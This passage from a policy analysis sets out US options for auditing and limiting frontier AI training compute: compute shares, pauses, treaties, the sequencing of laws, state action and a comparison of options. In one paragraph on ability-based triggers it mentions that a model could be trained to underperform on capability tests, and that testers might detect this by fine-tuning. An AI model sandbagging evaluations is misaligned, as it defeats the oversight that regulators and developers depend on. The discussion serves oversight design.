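The company could still complete three 10^26 FLOP training runs a year. This option slows a developer but does not cap how much it can train, and the free share grows as the company adds chips. Auditors would concentrate on the other 95%, because the company could secretly finish such a run in 23 days using the safety chips alone.

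The AI Futures Project considered several ways around the customer share. A developer could sell computing to a friendly company that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both, so auditors would have to examine data purchases as well as chips, and find out who owned the largest customers.

The group's more unusual idea is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with the safety share. Auditors would find it very difficult to tell whether research improved safety or just made a model more capable, since much of it does both. Under this rule, they would mainly have to check that companies had published what was required. A company that used these chips for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

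Compulsory publication could make the safety work less relevant, because researchers might avoid testing a company's best systems if the details would become public. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, letting companies withhold code that would reveal a model's design, and raising the share later. It also assumes that the work would still improve capabilities somewhat, by about as much as giving companies another 5% of their compute. An order to publish code would probably face stronger speech and trade-secret objections than a confidential report of chip-hours, so Congress should make this share a separate duty.

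Fixed shares would also hurt new companies. A start-up with 32,000 H100s and no customers could use 1,600 of them freely and would need about five years for a run that the whole cluster could finish in 90 days. Exempting small companies would help, but only if the law counted affiliates as part of the same company. Otherwise, a large developer could do its training through a start-up it controlled.

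The limit on models used for research addresses the July signatories' main worry. It would have little effect if progress stayed slow and a large effect if progress became very fast, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it. The group's modelling suggests that it would allow faster progress than minimum shares at first, and slower progress once systems became more capable.

Counting chip-hours is almost useless for checking this rule, because a model can help an engineer with an important idea using very little compute. Auditors would need to read records of how staff use the models. Companies could register a hash of each model on the day its training ended, and auditors could compare it with the hash of the model that answered an engineer's question nine months later. The law would have to state how much later fine-tuning gives a model a new end-of-training date.

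A risk cap is what the AI Futures Project would ideally like. Assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from a company's plans, and the government would set a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. A company could then earn permission to go faster by using a safer design. In the group's illustrative example the limit is about 1% a month for each of three companies. If each month's risk were independent, over 18 months that would add up to:

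1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

The group acknowledges that this is an extraordinary risk for a law to permit. It compares the limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group chose its limit because it thinks an unrestricted race could carry a 75% risk, and because it wanted an example in which the US stayed ahead of China.

The more practical difficulty is that nobody can measure such a risk. Two honest assessors might differ by a factor of ten, companies would press them for lower estimates, and an administration could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. Everyone can apply a compute share the same way, which seems a strong reason to start with that measure.

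### Why costly limits need better evidence

A company has little to gain from lying on a form about its chip-hours. Under a pause, the same lie could make it the only company with a new generation of models. The expected penalty is a simple product:

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of penalty

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $5 billion to a company. The FRONTIER Act's fines for obstructing an auditor for 90 days would total about $90 million, so cheating would be profitable even if detection were certain. If the company would instead lose its licence and assets, worth $50 billion, a chance of detection just above 10% would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. But executives may persuade themselves that the chance is lower. Competitors also have to trust the checks, because a company that suspects others of cheating has the same $5 billion reason to cheat.

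False alarms are also more harmful under a pause. One might close a product or start a criminal investigation, whereas under a reporting law it would lead to some awkward questions. Inspectors therefore need methods that miss fewer violations and accuse fewer innocent companies, and honest companies need a quick way to clear themselves. Letting companies keep selling inference reduces the temptation to cheat, and is probably cheaper than building a perfect detector.

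No court can fine a country that cheats. The other side's usual response is to start training again, which works only if it finds out in time. A government with 500,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in six days.

This is the main reason the AI Futures Project would accept embedded auditors under a domestic law but not under an international agreement. It thinks an American company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A government could interfere with equipment before it reached the building, and the US and China would struggle to agree on who the auditors should be. An international agreement would therefore need network taps or other hardware checks, and a search for "dark compute", the group's term for chips outside the agreement's control.

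### What would a pause rely on if it came tomorrow?

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. An immediate domestic pause would rely on embedded auditors, company records, staff interviews and heavy penalties. In published tests, power sensors have recognised training only on single chips, so auditors could treat their readings as a reason to investigate but not as proof.

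If nobody has prepared for a pause between countries, the group expects that each country might temporarily have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips.

A shutdown is easy to verify with existing equipment. A data centre with 500,000 H100s draws about 700 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A hidden 10^25 FLOP training run lasting a hundred days would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts. Inspectors would almost certainly notice that much power use if the data centre was supposed to be shut down. If it was operating normally, the run would add only 0.6% to the load, and ordinary changes in customer demand could hide it.

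If each chip could earn $2 an hour, the idle fleet would lose $24 million a day, and hospitals, banks and other users would lose the service. Governments would soon face pressure to make exceptions, each of which would make the meter less useful. A rule that allowed only inference would avoid most of these losses, but it needs checks that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. That is a good reason to fund research on those checks now, even for people who hope never to use them.

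Preparation would also help with the end of a pause. If companies kept buying chips during it, they could begin much larger training runs on the day it ended. The AI Futures Project worries that this spare computing power could produce very fast progress after an international agreement collapsed. A gradual restart would be safer, for instance with a limit on training compute that doubled every six months. A freeze on data centre construction would also limit the stockpile of chips, but it would be much harder on everyone who uses data centres for something else.

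### Would the lead pass to China?

The most common objection is that limiting American companies would let Chinese companies overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in raw capabilities is four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped. This is because Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms, and they would slow down without new ones to copy.

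The US could not use that whole year, since it would need time to restart. Suppose preparing, training and testing a new model took six months:

longest safe pause = catch-up time − restart time

With a catch-up time of 12 months, the US could pause for about six. If Chinese developers depended less on American work than the group believes, the catch-up time might be closer to the present lead. A catch-up time of eight months would allow a two-month pause, and four months would allow none. These figures are forecasters' judgements, and someone who doubts that distillation is important could reasonably use the group's own numbers to reject a pause.

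The group also replies that China might copy the American rules because it too wants to avoid a disaster, and that the practice inspectors gained at home would be useful in a later agreement. It adds that American companies are far from being able to keep a foreign government out of their systems, so a faster race might just give Chinese thieves better models to steal. If companies used a pause to improve their security, the US might end up with a larger lead where it mattered most.

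That last argument depends on companies doing the security work, and a pause alone would not make them do it. Congress could add a duty to protect model weights, with separate audits to check compliance. It should also let the president end the pause early if China was about to overtake the US, but only after publishing the reasons and giving Congress a chance to object. As Stan describes it, the Sanders bill would end its pause when the new department was ready, regardless of what had happened in China.

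The group's members disagree about when aggressive limits should start. They are confident that such limits would be right once AI can fully replace human programmers, and their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some clearly favour aggressive limits today and others see little benefit yet, though all support an immediate trial of moderate ones. An early pause could let China catch up, which would leave less room for a pause later, when the systems are more dangerous.

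### Training abroad

An American developer might respond to a pause by training in another country. Congress can regulate what American companies do overseas, but courts usually assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly says otherwise. The law should therefore state explicitly that it covers training by any US company or its subsidiaries, on chips they own or rent anywhere. It should also cover work that a US company pays a foreign company to do.

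A law that pauses training would need its own ban on sending a model's weights (its internal numbers) abroad to continue training, because the November export rule removed the classification for model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could send abroad in under half an hour.

A truly foreign company is harder to regulate, except through its supply of chips. The U.S. Senate moratorium bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require from Congress. Those laws would provide for safety reviews, union jobs at data centres, shared AI wealth and a ban on subsidies. Applied strictly, this test would rule out exports to almost every country, including close allies. The export ban would also not affect chips that foreign data centres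 already have.

A narrower condition would be more useful, under which the US sold chips freely to countries that limited training in a similar way and admitted inspectors, and restricted sales to those that did not. This would give allies a reason to join, though that incentive would weaken as other countries learned to make advanced chips. The condition would not stop experienced engineers from moving abroad, which Congress could do little to prevent in a free country.

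### What would a treaty require of Congress?

By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a domestic pause could gain about a year at best, while an international agreement might gain several years or even decades. Sanders and Casar also want the US to seek such agreements. The president can negotiate one, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators voted, the 56 Democrats expected in January would need 11 Republicans to join them.

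The Senate's consent to a treaty would not be enough to let inspectors into an American data centre. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is enforceable in American courts only if it was written to take effect by itself or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. An AI treaty would almost certainly need such a law, passed by both chambers, to create crimes, provide money and place duties on private companies.

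Congress can take a long time to pass the law that implements a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. If the recent trend continued, the largest training runs would grow eightfold during a similar 18-month gap. Congress could avoid the gap by drafting the treaty and the implementing act together, or by building the treaty on a domestic verification law that was already working.

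The president could instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Congress did for the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union. Opponents in the Senate could still delay it, but the president would not need 67 votes. A promise between presidents would need no vote and would be the easiest to break.

Whatever its form, the agreement would need a statute that let foreign inspectors bring approved equipment into private data centres and protected the companies' secrets during inspections. Routine annual visits would be far too infrequent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent. It let Soviet inspectors live near a rocket-motor plant in Utah and watch what left its gates, and American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory. Devices that record the traffic leaving a data centre would serve a similar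 purpose for AI.

The national-security exception in the chemical weapons act would be dangerous in an AI treaty because each government could describe its most advanced training as military work. If the US kept a right to refuse inspections, China would have the same right. Both countries would probably have to accept some checks on secret sites, perhaps limited to counting chips and measuring power.

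The US and China have a dialogue on AI, but it has not produced a binding limit on training or a right to inspect each other's data centres. The two governments could use the dialogue to agree on how to count operations and to jointly test network taps on a small cluster in a third country. They could do both without a treaty, and if the taps failed, they would find out before either country had stopped training.

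## In what order should the laws be passed, and what does each order cost?

The order depends first on votes. In the Congress that meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans will probably win both. The table assumes that every member votes.

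| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Ending debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 30 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

House Democrats could pass a bill without Republican votes even if 42 Democrats opposed it. But the Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda focused on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration, with early votes on Medicaid and health-insurance tax credits. An AI bill would have to compete with these for scarce floor time until mid-April.

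### What would the president sign?

Before the elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He has also promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). His main reason for opposing regulation is that it could slow the US in its race with China (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

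Some senators think Trump is more flexible than he sounds. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September that Trump was "not really dug in" against AI guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Bernie Sanders told McQue that the president "changes his mind every day". Both senators may be hoping to persuade him, so their remarks are weaker evidence than his own. Still, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which is hard to reconcile with a promise never to hold the industry back.

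A bill can also become law without President Trump's signature if he does nothing for ten days while Congress is in session. In *The new battle for Congress*, Lotz (2026) suggests that the administration might quietly let some bills through this way. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021, but that bill had far more Republican support than any AI safety bill has today.

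Measures that need only low political will could still pass, because they fit into larger bills that the president wants to sign. Binding duties on developers, which need moderate will, would require votes from four Republican senators, and the president would at least have to stay silent. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. He argues that heavy losses will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028.

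Hashim wrote that the morning after the elections. A month later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a bill, or on whether it should preempt state laws. Four Republican votes may be possible, since Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill on testing models and John Kennedy one on shutting them down. But the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September, according to Giella. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan may advance her rewritten FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. She could do that in the House, but she might lose votes she needs in the Senate.

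Limits on training need a lot of political will, and for now the president could probably stop them. One investment officer quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects a federal moratorium on data centres to meet "an immediate veto". In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't show how many would support a halt. Unless a serious accident changes minds, a limit may not have a realistic chance until a new president takes office in January 2029.

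### Committees and must-pass bills

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other bills from the same package cleared the House Science Committee in July, Saxena reports, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. Export control bills go through House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Dividing a verification law among these committees would avoid some delay, but Congress might then pass the research funding and not the audit requirement.

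A single committee on AI could keep the parts of the legislation together. House Democrats have not ruled one out, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A new committee would also need members, staff and rules before it could consider a bill, so sponsors with a finished text may prefer the existing committees.

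A measure that can't pass alone has its best chance in the annual defence bill, which has included rules for private companies before. Last year's bill included a law on American investment in certain foreign technology companies, with $150 million to carry it out and a 450-day deadline, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Domestic audits of AI companies have a weaker connection to defence, though supporters could argue that stolen or uncontrolled models threaten national security.

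But a provision in an early draft may not survive. Last year NVIDIA, with White House backing, persuaded negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, as Eastland recounts. The defence bill can also stall. In July 2026 a Senate vote to begin debate on it failed 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The next defence bill will probably not become law until December 2027.

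Spending bills are a quicker way to pay for test equipment, though congressional rules discourage members from using them to impose new duties on companies. Congress could use a renewal of the Defense Production Act to clarify whether the Act's inspection power covers chip records.

### What has to come first?

Some steps can't begin until others are finished. Auditors need a register of chips before they can do compute accounting. It would be unfair to fine a company for miscounting operations before an agency has said how to count them. Power sensors should pass a test on a working cluster before anyone is required to install them.

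A record-keeping law needs almost nothing else in place first, so it could require companies to preserve their job logs, billing records and power readings from the day the president signs it. This is also the most urgent step, because companies may otherwise delete the logs. Congress can settle the technical standard later, and auditors can then apply it to the preserved records.

| Step | What it needs first | Likely time after enactment | Basis for the time |
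|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | A list of which records to keep | Immediate | Assumption |
| Register of large clusters | A definition of covered chips | 6 months | Assumption |
| Rule creating a technical duty | Clear authority from Congress | 12 to 15 months | One year in the Chip Security Act; 450 days in the investment law |
| First annual audits | Records, a register and trained auditors | About 12 months | FRONTIER Act |
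| First reports from licensed auditors | Licensing rules, then licences | About 30 months | FRONTIER Act deadlines, with an assumed six months to license a firm |
| Tested sensors or network taps | A cluster to test them on and a pass mark | 18 to 24 months | Assumption; Lucid's small pilot has 18 months |
| New monitoring features in chips | An agreed specification | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Estimate cited by Ansari |

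Most of this work can overlap. While companies compile the register, CAISI can test sensors and the agency can hire auditors. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government vet auditors and negotiate their access before any law requires it, which could save several months. If Congress authorises a sensor rule in advance, officials can also draft the rule during the tests.

Requirements on chips would take the longest to have an effect. NVIDIA has released a major new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Engineers settle most of a chip's features well before its release, so a requirement passed in late 2027 would probably miss the generation after Rubin, and the first chips that meet it would reach customers around 2030. That date is a guess based on the pattern of releases. Even then, companies would own millions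 of older chips.

### Building the tools first

Mistakes do less damage in tests than after a law takes effect. If a sensor raises thousands of false alarms on a test cluster, engineers can fix it before Congress orders every data centre to install it. If the order comes first, companies will waste money and inspectors will lose credibility. Waiting for the tests also lets Congress require stronger evidence than auditors can provide now.

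The Institute for Progress comes closest to supporting this order. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that their preferred way of pacing AI will be impossible without preparation. They also fear that a public backlash could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, if nothing better is ready. But they want Congress to legislate now on incident reports, whistleblowers and how companies manage the risks of automated research.

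An illustrative timeline, assuming nothing goes badly wrong:

- **October 2027:** Money for a test cluster arrives with the new fiscal year.
- **April 2029:** CAISI publishes the results of 18 months of tests.
- **December 2029:** Congress adds a verification mandate to the defence bill.
- **December 2030:** The Commerce Department issues the final rule.
- **Mid-2031:** Inspectors receive the first verified accounts of chip use.

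If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs would be 512 times as big in mid-2031 as in January 2027. Growth may well slow before then because chips and electricity are limited, but even if compute doubled only once a year, the largest runs would be about 23 times as big.

If an accident in 2028 made Congress willing to act, officials would have some promising equipment and a better idea of which methods fail. But they would have no register of chips, no compulsory logs from the previous year and no auditors inside the companies, so they would have to start by counting the chips during the crisis.

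If interest faded instead, the country would lose relatively little, because the test cluster and the published results would still exist even if Congress stopped paying the staff. If Congress never passed a mandate, the tools could still help enforce export controls, but American developers would not have to prove anything about their training. There is also a risk that no test would ever seem good enough, since companies could always give Congress a reasonable-sounding argument for waiting for the next one.

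### Auditing now and tightening later

Auditors can already check job logs and add up chip-hours. After a year of this in a data centre, an auditor will know which records engineers routinely get wrong and which sensors would be worth buying. Congress could also use whatever majority it has in 2027 rather than hope for a similar one in 2029.

Support for mandatory audits is fairly broad. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, as seeing "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But most of this support is for general safety audits, and some of it might disappear if the same bill also required developers to account for their chip-hours.

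In this illustration, the president signs a law in the middle of 2027:

- **June 2027:** Companies must start preserving their records.
- **December 2027:** They register their chips and large clusters.
- **June 2028:** Annual audits begin, covering the year since enactment.
- **June 2029:** CAISI certifies the first sensor or network tap.
- **June 2030:** The largest sites finish installing it.

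The first compulsory checks would come three years earlier than in the tools-first timeline. They could also reach back to a training run in the summer of 2027, which the tools-first order would leave unrecorded. By the earlier estimate, auditing a company with 500,000 H100s would cost about $3.6 million a year.

Those audits would miss some false records, and a company could then advertise a clean result it didn't deserve. The promised tightening also might not happen, because companies that had built their systems around the original standard would have a reason to defend it. That is another reason to put the final standard and its deadline in the statute.

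If political will rose suddenly, Congress could add a limit on training and start enforcing it within weeks, because this system would already have a register, a year of logs and auditors on site. The law would stay in force if political will later faded, since repeal would also need 60 Senate votes. But a president who disliked it could leave posts empty and never approve a stricter standard.

The worst outcome would be a weak federal audit that replaced stronger state laws in return for Republican votes. To guard against this, the bill could preempt state laws only once federal audits begin, and end the preemption if the agency stops conducting them. If Congress never passed the bill, its supporters would have spent a session negotiating without result. They could protect themselves by seeking funding for tests in a separate bill.

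### Limiting training first

The case for an early limit is that the other two orders may be too slow. If AI systems begin to do most AI research in 2027 or 2028, the first useful audit could come after the most dangerous training runs. A simple limit, such as allowing companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers, could start with the auditors and records available now.

The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause but is divided over when. It gives two reasons not to wait until AI can replace human programmers. The government might change its mind in the meantime, and AI might reach a more dangerous milestone before everyone agrees that it has passed this one.

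A new group called Irreplaceable wants to go further and halt all frontier development. AP reports that the group has launched a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

This illustration needs an event that makes the president accept a limit:

- **March 2027:** Congress passes an emergency law after a serious accident.
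- **April 2027:** The pause begins. Officials and outside auditors enter the largest companies and record a hash of each frontier model.
- **July 2027:** Companies finish registering their large clusters.
- **October 2027:** Training resumes under minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.
- **Mid-2028:** Officials start adjusting those shares according to tests of what the models can do.

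The pause lasts six months, the longest safe pause on the earlier estimate of how fast China could catch up. Its cost depends on how many chips stand idle. Suppose a company with 500,000 H100s normally uses 125,000 of them for its own work, and finds outside customers for only half of those:

62,500 idle chips × $2 an hour × 24 hours × 183 days ≈ $550 million

That is about 150 years of the audits in the previous illustration, before counting any ground the company loses to foreign competitors.

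Even people who want to slow AI have a reason to object to fixed limits. In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, most of the extra time gained from fixed shares comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. An early limit is therefore much less attractive if officials never refine it.

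If political will rises suddenly, this is the only order that can take effect within weeks. But lawmakers in a hurry will use whatever text is available, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act still lacks a chip register and an interim enforcer, so someone should draft those provisions in advance.

If political support faded after a few months, companies would press for exceptions and then for an early end to the limit. They could restart training with stockpiled data and new chips, so the register and record-keeping duties should last longer than the limit. If there were never enough political support, a vetoed bill would leave training unchanged, though Lotz notes that vetoes of popular bills could help Democrats in the 2028 election.

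### Duties that start automatically

Congress could avoid choosing a single order by writing later steps into the first law. A stricter duty would then begin when an agency certified a verification method or when AI systems reached a stated level of ability. That duty could take effect a few weeks after being triggered, while the Chip Security Act will have taken about 19 months from introduction to signature if it becomes law this December.

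For a monitoring method, the statute might give the largest sites 12 months to install any sensor that passed a public test. To pass, the sensor might have to catch 95% of the hidden training jobs that a hostile team ran on a 1,000-chip cluster, with no more than one false alarm a month. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips running for a month, or about 730,000 chip-hours, would produce about 83,000 false alarms. To meet the standard, the monitor's false-alarm rate per chip would have to fall by a factor of about 83,000, or the system would have to combine readings before raising an alarm.

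Triggers based on ability are harder to write. Fist and colleagues want the government to specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If such a threshold were crossed, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring general ability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

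Testers would need access to internal models. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumped. Some of the tests should stay private so developers can't prepare for them.

Congress could also start with the strict rule and relax it when the conditions are met. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill of this kind, which would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place (Crowell & Moring). The order affects who gains from delay. Developers have a reason to find fault with a test if its success would bring them new duties. If success would instead let them resume training, they have a reason to lend engineers and equipment, but also to press for an easy test.

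Officials could abuse either kind of trigger by refusing to certify a method they disliked or approving a poor one. The statute should set a deadline for each decision, require officials to publish the test results, and let outsiders sue officials who miss the deadline. Courts have long accepted laws with this general kind of trigger. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law under which duties took effect once the president found certain facts.

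### Could the states go first?

Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Many states were already passing AI laws in June, six months after Trump warned them not to (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). Democrats will hold 30 governorships in January, their first majority since 2011, and they won full control of six more state governments.

A state bill doesn't need the support of Republican senators or the president. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. On the same schedule, a law requiring registers and job logs could start in January 2028, a few months before the first federal audits in the illustration above. Setting up its own compute audits in that time would be harder for a state, because it would have to find the auditors.

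State inspectors would see only some of a developer's chips. A developer with a quarter of its chips in California could do its training in Texas. California could demand totals for the whole company, but the company would probably argue in court that the state was regulating business elsewhere. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling on California's pork standards weakened that argument but did not rule it out. Congress could also preempt the state law soon after it took effect.

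It is also unclear whether states want to do this. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring, but much of the anger is about electricity and the environment. A governor could satisfy those voters by blocking construction without checking what existing chips compute. Still, even a short-lived state law would make some companies count their chips and keep their logs. Purser also thinks state laws are pressuring Congress to act.

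### The options side by side

The ratings below are judgements. "Assurance" means how likely inspectors would be to discover an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations by a US company.

| Option | Political will | Speed | Assurance | Cost to developers | Reversibility | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund tests and standards | Low | Results in two to three years | None by itself | None | Very easy; funding can lapse each year | Low, though large firms could shape the standards |
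| State registers and audits | Moderate, in one state | About a year for registers; longer for audits | Partial | Low, but higher if states' rules differ | Fairly easy; Congress could preempt them | Low to moderate |
| Federal register, records and audits | Moderate | First audits about a year after enactment | Fair for known developers; weaker for hidden sites | Low; a few million dollars a year for the largest | Hard to repeal, easy to neglect | Moderate; leaks or selective enforcement |
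| Audits with a trigger for certified tools | Moderate | Same for audits; two to three years for tools | Good if the tools pass | Low at first, then the price of equipment | Hard to repeal; officials could delay certification | Moderate; pressure on the testers |
| Limits triggered by AI ability | Moderate to pass, high to keep | Weeks after the trigger | Depends on audits already in place | None before the trigger, high after it | Moderate; companies would lobby hardest once it began | Moderate to high; disputed test scores |
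| Immediate temporary pause | High | Weeks | Fair with auditors on site; poor for small jobs | Very high | Legally easy to end, but lost time is gone | Moderate; exceptions for favoured companies |
| Minimum shares of compute | High | Several months | Fair, and better with a register | High | Easy to adjust | Fairly low; the same percentages apply to everyone |
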